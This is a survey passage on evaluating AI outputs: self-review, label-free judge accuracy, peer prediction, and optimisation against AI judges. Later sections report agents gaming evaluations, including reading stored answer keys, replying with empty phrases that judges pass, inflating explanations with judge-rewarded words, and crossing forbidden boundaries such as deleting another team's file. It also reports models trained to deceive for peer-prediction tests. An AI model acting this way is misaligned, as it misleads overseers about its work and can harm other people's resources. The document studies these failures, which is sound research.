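Self-review can help only if a model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement, the *generation–verification gap*:

1. The model answers each question many times.
2. The same model scores every answer.
3. The researchers keep the answers with high scores.
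4. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and its review passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Of the kept answers, 84% are right, a gap of 14 points over the original 70%.

Choosing among answers in this way tolerates more mistakes in the model's checking than revising them does. It helps whenever the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, however accurate the model already is. If the model rejects a right answer, it only has to try again, whereas revising that answer can make it wrong.

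Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models of different sizes. In school mathematics, the smallest models had no useful gap. With a suitable scoring method, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. The table shows two other tasks for Qwen 2 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
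|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

For trivia, recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, so there was almost no gap between the two at any model size. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a gap in experiments with invented facts, but only when the model's exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

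Sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model benefited, because the smaller ones couldn't reliably check a solution. The gap between checking and solving therefore depends on the model's skill as well as on the task.

The gap also shrank when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own best-scored answers. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Lu and colleagues similarly found that newer reasoning models gain little from self-review. They attribute this to the checking these models already do while answering.

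In harder mathematics, there is some evidence that models are better at judging steps than at getting them right. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions to difficult problems, with human verdicts as ground truth. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

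### Proof systems that check themselves

Open problems in mathematics are a natural use for self-review, because they have no answer key. Some can be solved by finding an object, such as a number with a certain property, which a program can check. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the vast majority require a general proof. A person or a model has to read that proof unless someone translates it into a language such as Lean.

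Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do this reading. Before training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply tended to call it correct, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They dealt with this in four steps:

1. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the team trained a verifier to predict the scores.
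2. The verifier could get the score right while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded its criticisms too, and the team trained a second checker to confirm that the flaws were real.
3. The team trained a prover to write a proof along with an assessment of it. The proof's quality counted for 76% of the reward and the honesty of the assessment for 24%.
4. As the prover improved, the verifier criticised each new proof many times, and the second checker confirmed or rejected the criticisms. The results became new training labels for the verifier.

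Under this reward, a prover that claims a fatally flawed proof is complete earns nothing. If it instead scores that proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the prover has an incentive to admit a flaw and a stronger one to repair it.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely, and in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The method therefore greatly reduces the need for expert labels, but it still requires some to start.

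On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

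Prompting alone can also work. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a cycle of checking and revising. Using it, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved five of the same six Olympiad problems, far more than they solved without it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a similar cycle for research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in a study of 700 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four open ones on its own.

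### Can an outsider rely on a self-review?

Better answers are useful, but an evaluator also needs to know which answers to trust. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the model keeps every wrong answer it doesn't fix. It then keeps 87 answers, of which 63, or 72%, are right. Knowing that the model kept an answer therefore raises an evaluator's confidence in it only from 70% to 72%. Knowing that the model changed an answer is more informative, because only 6 of the 13 changed answers are right. An evaluator could send those 13 to human reviewers.

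A stricter review can provide better evidence. Experts judged 20 of DeepSeekMath-V2's 24 competition proofs fully correct, and all 20 had passed all 64 of the model's own assessments. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real flaws. But even if no flawed proof passed all 64 assessments, a sample of 20 is too small to rule out an error rate of up to 14% among passing proofs, at 95% confidence. The assessments also come from one model, so they may all miss the same errors.

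Reading a model's explanation may not help an outsider much in judging its answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared how well the written justifications of seven models help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The more accurate models did no better overall, and their justifications for wrong answers were harder to recognise as wrong than those of small models.

An outside evaluator can treat a model's review of its own work as a proxy score and test it against human labels, as with any other AI judge. For catching mistakes, a different model is usually a better choice. In Lu and colleagues' tests of 37 models, reviewers from another model family gave the largest gains and self-review the smallest. Kohli's results with a panel of judges suggest that the advantage of using a model from another developer can be small, so the evaluator should measure it on the task at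 hand.

Some research systems already build on claims that only a model has reviewed. *Turing Agent* (2026) names two, Danus and Ansatz, that add intermediate results to a shared store once a language model approves them, without a formal proof check. A mistake the model misses can affect every later result that depends on it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating a model's screening, an expert's review and a formal check as the same kind of evidence. In the study of 700 Erdős problems, the AI screened the candidate solutions before human experts evaluated them.

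## Can outputs be judged with no human labels at all?

Apart from machine checks, every method so far has needed some human labels, if only to test an AI judge. Sometimes no labels are available, because the task is too hard for the people on hand or nobody has time. An evaluator can still count how often several judges agree. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the evaluator can use those counts to work out how accurate each judge is.

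### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three AI judges give yes-or-no verdicts on the same outputs. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the first and third agree 66% of the time, and the second and third 62%.

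An evaluator who has only these three agreement rates can recover the first judge's accuracy:

1. Double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.
2. Define a judge's *edge* as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. When errors are independent, each number from step 1 is the product of two judges' edges.
3. Multiply the two numbers that involve the first judge and divide by the one that doesn't: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The other two edges cancel, which leaves the square of the first judge's edge.
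4. The square root is 0.8, so the accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives an accuracy of 10%. Judges that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as the original three. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the judges beat chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but less so for questions to which most models tend to give the same wrong answer.

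If the assumptions hold, the method is fairly efficient. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, agreement on 1,000 unlabelled outputs would estimate the first judge's accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, about the same as with 144 human labels.

The method overestimates accuracy when the judges' errors are positively correlated. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the value Kohli measured on one dataset. Each pair agrees on 74% of outputs, and the formula puts their accuracy at 85%. Three copies of the same judge would always agree, so the formula would put their accuracy at 100%.

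*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) tested the formula on programs that decide whether a phrase names a particular kind of thing, such as a river or a fruit. One program used the adjectives near the phrase, another the verbs, and a third the surrounding wording. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. Although the programs used different evidence, pairs of them were wrong together about nine times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

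Platanios and colleagues then dropped the assumption of independence and added a program that looked at spelling. Many combinations of error rates and correlations fit the same agreement rates, so they chose the one closest to independence. This reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates to 0.5 points, and the estimates ranked the four programs correctly in all 15 categories. On brain scans, the gap was 4.4 points with eight programs and 11 with only four. The method assumes that errors are as independent as the data allow, which is doubtful for AI judges.

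### Estimating each judge's error rates

Doctors faced this problem long before AI judges existed. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer. For AI judges, their method works like this:

1. Guess the right verdict on each output, for example by majority vote.
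2. Treat the guesses as correct and count each judge's mistakes, with separate rates for good and bad outputs.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method produces a verdict on each output as well as an accuracy for each judge. Suppose half of the outputs given to the three judges above are good. If the 90% judge passes an output and the other two fail it, the odds that it is good are 9 to 9.3, or about even. If all three pass it, the odds are 84 to 1.

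Those odds are far too optimistic when judges share mistakes. When Kohli tried a method of this kind on his nine judges, it hardly improved on a majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves the remaining mirror-image problem by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

Sorting outputs into classes causes a further error if quality is a matter of degree. *AGORA* (2026) proves that in this case the Dawid–Skene method falls short by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of outputs grows.

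### Can independence be tested?

Three judges are too few to test whether their errors are independent. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, and because the shares of the eight combinations add up to 100%, only seven of those shares can vary freely. The Dawid–Skene method has seven unknowns, which are the share of good outputs and two error rates per judge, so estimating them uses all seven numbers and leaves none to check the fit. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three medical tests and concludes that the estimates "have no basis" when independence fails.

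With a fourth judge, there are 15 numbers from which to estimate nine unknowns. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) conjectures that if all four groups of three judges give the same estimates, the judges' errors are uncorrelated.

In practice, such tests are weak. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Three standard checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the datasets. But they identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and flagged the two independent tests instead 50% to 65% of the time. Assuming independence led to overestimates of the share of sick patients that the correlated tests caught, typically by 9 percentage points and in some cases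 by 40.

Adding correlations to the model may not fix this. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that with few tests, it may be impossible to tell from the data which correlations are right, and that the wrong ones bias the estimates. Medical researchers can sometimes tell from biology which tests will fail together. This is harder with AI judges because most of them share training data, designs and prompts, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues.

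Even a flawed estimate can be better than trusting one judge completely. In simulations with medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence did much less harm than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Paying for predictive answers

Agreement can also be used as a reward. *Peer prediction* gives people or models a higher reward for answers that help to predict others' answers. Economists designed it for reports that nobody can verify, such as students' grades for one another's essays.

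Simply paying graders for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose 90% of essays are good and two graders are each right 80% of the time. If both grade honestly, they agree on 68% of essays. A grader who passes everything without reading would agree with an honest one 74% of the time and earn more. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called *correlated agreement*, which takes the rate at which two graders agree on the same essay and subtracts the rate at which their verdicts match on different essays. The lazy grader matches the honest one 74% of the time in both cases and scores zero. Two honest graders match on different essays only about 61.5% of the time, so each scores about 6.5 percentage points.

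Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Their method needs several models that answer the question, called participants, and at least one other model, called the expert, although it can be much weaker than the participants:

1. Every participant answers the question.
2. The expert calculates how probable one participant's answer is. Call that participant the target.
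3. The expert reads the answer of another participant, the source, and recalculates the probability of the target's answer.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer, given the source's) − log P(target's answer).
5. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages each participant's earnings as a source.

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, the source earns log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability falls to 5%, the source loses about 0.7.

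The scoring favours well-informed answers because people who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while people who can't solve it are little help in predicting a solver's answer.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an *equilibrium*, which means no participant can expect a higher score by changing its own answers while everyone else stays honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher average score. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs (a *shared prior*) about which answers are likely and how one participant's answer relates to another's.

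Critics of peer prediction often point out that honesty is only one equilibrium among many. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that in some versions uninformative reports can score at least as well as honest ones. Qiu and colleagues' score avoids this in the simplest case, where every participant always answers "C". The expert can't use one answer to predict the next, so everyone scores zero. This is still an equilibrium, because nobody can score higher by being the only one to answer honestly, but everyone would score higher if all answered honestly.

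Participants can coordinate in other ways and score just as well as they would by being honest. If they all swap "yes" and "no" and the expert expects this, their answers predict one another as well as before. This is another form of the 10% solution from the first example. The theorem also covers only whether participants report what they believe, so participants who share a misconception can all report it honestly and score well.

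Models with different training won't have the same prior. A second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts, with their beliefs drawn from the same population. The required number of each is at least

(16K/ε) × log(K/ε + A/δ),

where K measures how much the beliefs vary and how strongly answers predict one another, ε is the most that anyone can gain by lying, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 5%, this comes to about 720 participants and 720 experts. The real requirement may be much lower, but the main experiments used only a few participants and usually one expert, so they can't rely on this guarantee.

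### How peer prediction did in tests

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers only to check the results. In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The Llama model regained most of the lost accuracy. It regained less when an AI judge supplied the preferences, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

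A second test compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, nearly zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The most surprising result is that peer prediction got better at separating honest participants from deceptive ones as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. The team told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Peer prediction worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, whereas AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

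Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on what it reads. A strong expert can often work out the target's answer alone, so a deceptive source hardly changes its prediction. A weak expert that relies on a deceptive source predicts much worse, and the source loses more.

That trend has exceptions. In a separate comparison of pairs of models, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair. The lowest figure came from a 3-billion-parameter expert with 7-billion-parameter participants. One of the best results came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, the reverse of what the trend predicts.

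A strong expert can also reward wrong answers. The table gives the correlation between a participant's score and whether its answer was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
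| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that such correlations tend to be low when a continuous score predicts a yes-or-no outcome, but that doesn't explain why the 7-billion-parameter expert's correlation is negative. They recommend choosing the expert by testing several on a few tasks with known answers, which requires labels.

Coordinated lying also caused problems. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant lied, but lower when two or three did. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, though mixed when three of the four lied.

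### Proving that a judge must be wrong

Consistency checks need fewer assumptions. If two judges give different verdicts on the same output, at least one is wrong, whether or not the judges are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that complete agreement doesn't rule out any possibility, including that every judge is wrong.

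*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into an alarm. A user sets a minimum standard for the judges, and the alarm sounds if no possible answer key would let them all meet it. In the paper's example, two judges compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench. One judge chose reply A 5 times, reply B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

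Suppose each grader must be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs where A is the correct verdict, and likewise for B and for ties. The second grader chose A 4 times, so A can be the correct verdict on at most 5 pairs. By the same reasoning, a tie can be correct on at most 4. The first grader chose B 10 times, so B can be correct on at most 14. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader must fail the requirement.

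Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also sounds at a standard of 50%, but this seems to be a mistake. If the answer key had 7 As, 13 Bs and 5 ties, both graders could be right on more than half of each kind. Their verdicts therefore don't show that either grader falls short of that standard.

The alarm has no false positives as long as a correct answer key exists. But it can't identify which judge is wrong, and it doesn't go off when judges make the same mistake. It is most useful as a low-effort warning that a panel needs attention.

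Comparing outputs across related tasks can reveal more contradictions. In a later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues use rules such as two categories being mutually exclusive. If one program calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong.

### Challenging a judge to show its understanding

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) presents the *No-Data Algorithm*, which questions a judge about its own verdicts. The method is based on an idea from cryptography, where someone can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. The algorithm requires a list of yes-or-no criteria and a rule that combines them into a verdict.

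Suppose a product review counts as positive if it meets at least two of three criteria: it recommends the product, praises its quality and reports no fault. The judge labels a review, then must write a different one that meets the same criteria and so should get the same label. A verifier chooses at random whether to check that the new review's parts match the original's on each criterion or that the overall pattern of criteria is the same. The judge can't change the new review after learning which check it faces.

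de Wynter proves that a judge without the relevant knowledge survives r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or 1 in 64 after the three rounds used in the experiments. One experiment applied the method to labelling text in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data.

The proof assumes that the criteria and the combining rule fully determine the true label. If a user writes poor criteria, a judge can pass by applying them well. Neither challenge uses the label, so a judge that understood the criteria but combined them wrongly could apparently pass too. Someone also has to check the criteria, which is easy for "mentions a price" but about as hard as the original problem for "argues persuasively".

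### Running the same model again

A model can take the place of its own peers, because it can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, published a method in September that scores a model this way:

1. Give the model a random task and record its answer.
2. Run it again on the same task until it gives a matching answer, and count the attempts.
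3. Run it on other random tasks until it gives an answer that matches the first one, and count those attempts too.
4. Pay more the longer the second search takes compared with the first.

With a suitable scoring formula, the average score equals the *mutual information* between task and answer, which measures how much the answer reveals about which task the model received. If a model always answers "pass", both searches find a match immediately and the model scores zero. Robertson proves that a model can't raise its expected score by distorting its answers, and most of the results have proofs in Lean. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the method needs at most five answers on average. It hasn't yet been tested in experiments.

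Independent reruns are easier to get than independent judges, because the evaluator controls how the model runs. But a high score shows only that verdicts carry information about the task, not that they are correct. A judge that always repeats its verdict and passes half of all essays gets the maximum score for pass-or-fail verdicts, even if it passes the longer half or the worse half. The score can therefore expose a judge that ignores the work or answers at random, but it can't establish that the judge's standards are good.

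### Drawing out what a model already knows

In *unsupervised elicitation*, researchers try to get a model to apply a concept it learned in training, such as truth or helpfulness, without showing it any correct labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model as a whole. They score a set by

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

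where predictability is a sum of log probabilities and α sets the balance between the two parts. Labelling every answer "true" would make the labels very predictable. The second part prevents this by penalising, for example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem that both count as correct.

The search has four steps:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and let the model choose its most likely label, given the labels so far.
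3. If the new label contradicts an old one, change either or both to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the result only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers can then train the model on the labels. On school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it beat training on labels from individual human raters. Wen and colleagues doubted results this strong, so one of them reproduced them with separate code.

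The paper also tested the method on a task at which models are much better than people, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60%. This test is the most relevant to work that people can't judge, though checking the method still required known answers.

Finally, they used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labelled pairs, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, but better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't directly measure what people would prefer.

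The method depends on the desired concept being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a user who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the poems or the question indicated this preference. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why the method works elsewhere, which treats a trained model's sense of which labels fit together as a good starting guess about the world. If that guess is wrong, coherent labels can be wrong too.

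In realistic data, the model may find some other prominent concept instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with such distractions, and every method it tested did worse on them. Some methods also did poorly when one label was much more common than the other, and many were overconfident on questions of value that have no settled answer. Combining several predictors helped only partly. Without labels, an evaluator might never notice these failures.

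### Which assumptions can be tested?

Each of these methods replaces labels with an assumption, and most of the assumptions are hard to test without labels.

| Method | What it assumes | Test without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from agreement, including Dawid–Skene | Judges beat chance and err independently | None for beating chance; a weak one for independence, with at least four judges |
| Peer prediction | Beliefs are similar and participants don't coordinate | No reliable one |
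| Consistency alarm | A correct answer key exists | None, though the assumption is mild |
| No-Data Algorithm | The criteria and combining rule define the right label | None |
| Replication | Reruns are independent, and informative answers are good ones | Possible for the reruns, but not for the quality of the answers |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The most coherent concept is the intended one | None |

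A few labels can settle some of these doubts. In the example with three judges, an evaluator must decide whether the first judge is right 90% or 10% of the time. Five randomly chosen labelled outputs would give the correct answer more than 99% of the time. Correlated errors take more labels to detect. If the judges' agreement implied 85% accuracy but the true figure was 70%, 100 random labels would almost always reveal the gap.

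Medical statisticians have reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency, a follow-up study by Albert and Dodd found that knowing the true diagnosis for a small percentage of patients was enough to make the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about which tests fail together. If an evaluator can get even a few trustworthy labels, these methods are therefore better as a supplement to the labels than as a replacement.

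When nobody can supply labels, the evaluator can test the method on easier tasks with known answers. Success there is evidence that the method works, but the harder tasks may differ in a way that makes it fail. For instance, judges that make independent mistakes on easy questions may all make the same mistake on hard ones.

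## What happens when models are optimised against their evaluator?

An AI judge that is reliable on ordinary outputs can be unreliable on outputs from a search or a training run. One reason is that the share of passed answers that are correct depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, then out of every 10,000 answers the judge passes 1,900 correct ones and 800 wrong ones, so about 70% of the answers it passes are correct. On harder questions, where only 1% of answers are correct, it passes 95 correct answers and 990 wrong ones, so fewer than 9% of the answers it passes are correct.

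The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, and the difference in results is a *base-rate effect*. For even half of the passed answers to be correct in the second case, the judge would have to pass fewer than 1% of wrong answers. The effect matters most when a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem it can rarely solve. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can allow for it.

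*Reward hacking* means scoring well with an evaluator without doing what its designers wanted to reward. Unlike the base-rate effect, it changes the judge's error rates.

### Training that finds the judge's faults

Suppose the same judge passes 10% of wrong answers because one wrong answer in ten has a kind of flaw that it never notices. It rejects all the others. A developer keeps the answers that pass, trains the model to produce answers like them, and repeats the process. If the model imitates them perfectly, this is what happens:

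| Rounds of training | Answers the judge passes | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 20% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 47% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 16% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes every answer that the judge can recognise as wrong. The judge passes all the wrong answers that remain but only 95% of correct ones, so each further round slightly favours the wrong ones. A correction that assumes the judge still passes 10% of wrong answers, as it did before the first round, would fail. A developer who saw only the judge's score would think the model was still improving.

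Optimising a model too far against its evaluator is called *over-optimisation*. Gao and colleagues studied it in 2023 with reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the familiar pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality first improves and then declines. Not every faulty judge causes this. If a judge gives every answer the same undeserved bonus, it still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

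Human evaluators also have faults that a model can learn to exploit. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can run into a judge's faults without training a model. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes several answers to a question and the judge picks one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as the judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

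Most of the correlation came from differences between questions. Some questions had mostly good answers and others mostly poor ones, and the judge could tell these apart. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. But some of those pairs were very easy, and Landesberg found that direct comparison helped less consistently with four answers to choose from.

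With more answers to choose from, there is a greater chance that the judge badly overrates one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a limit for a panel of judges whose scores the evaluator averages. On average, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most

b + σ√(2 ln K),

where K is the number of answers, σ is the typical size of the panel's error, and b is any error that the panel makes equally on every answer to the question. The square root grows slowly, from 1.7 with 4 answers to 2.6 with 32. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than on a bell curve. Training can break this assumption, because it can make the answers that cause large errors common.

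A panel reduces σ only by averaging out errors that the judges don't share. The scores can't reveal shared errors, because an answer that every judge overrates by one point gets the same scores as an answer that is truly one point better. Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor warning sign, and the evaluator needs some outside evidence of quality.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics questions, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of them. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer for 12 questions, compared with 9 for the single judge that had looked best beforehand. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. Using a panel seems to help a little, though this was only one task with weak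 models.

### Judges that pass empty answers

Sometimes training finds a very simple fault in the evaluator. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was noticed when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was replying with short stock phrases, which the AI judge kept marking as correct even though it had the right answers to compare them with.

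The team then tried ten replies with no content on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, the most successful reply passed about 80% of the time with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 29% with GPT-4o, and 3% to 4% with GPT-o1 and Claude 4. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. But even a 4% pass rate can ruin a training run on hard problems, because a model whose real attempts pass less often than that gets more reward for replies with no content.

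Retraining the judge largely fixed this fault. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as failures, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller retrained judge passed almost none of the empty replies on the general questions, and its verdicts on real answers still closely matched people's. The larger one still passed up to 5% of the empty replies on another set of questions. This kind of retraining only covers types of fault that someone has already noticed.

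### Agents improved by an AI judge

Developers can also improve an AI agent by changing its instructions. One model rewrites the instructions, an AI judge scores the agent's work, and the developer keeps the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. The ten test sets had only 9 to 100 cases each, and most results come from single runs.

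In one optimisation loop, the optimiser added words the judge rewarded to the agent's explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the score and lowers true quality. That definition would exclude this case, although the score was just as misleading. A person can at least read new instructions and notice a suspicious change, which is much harder when optimisation changes a model's weights.

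Agents also found a way to read stored answers. On a set of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, but in a sealed environment without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. A faulty reference answer in one case accidentally exposed the cheating. No honest review would produce that answer, so a perfect score was impossible without seeing the key.

Optimisation can turn a single wrong label into a lasting fault. In one case, a software error had labelled a contract acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly objected, the judge counted the objection as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

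Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code. Rewriting its grading criteria four times did not help. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more matches out of 54, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores, so the gain needs replication.

### How often do agents cheat?

An agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to cheat than a model that only writes answers. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering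 with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
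| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

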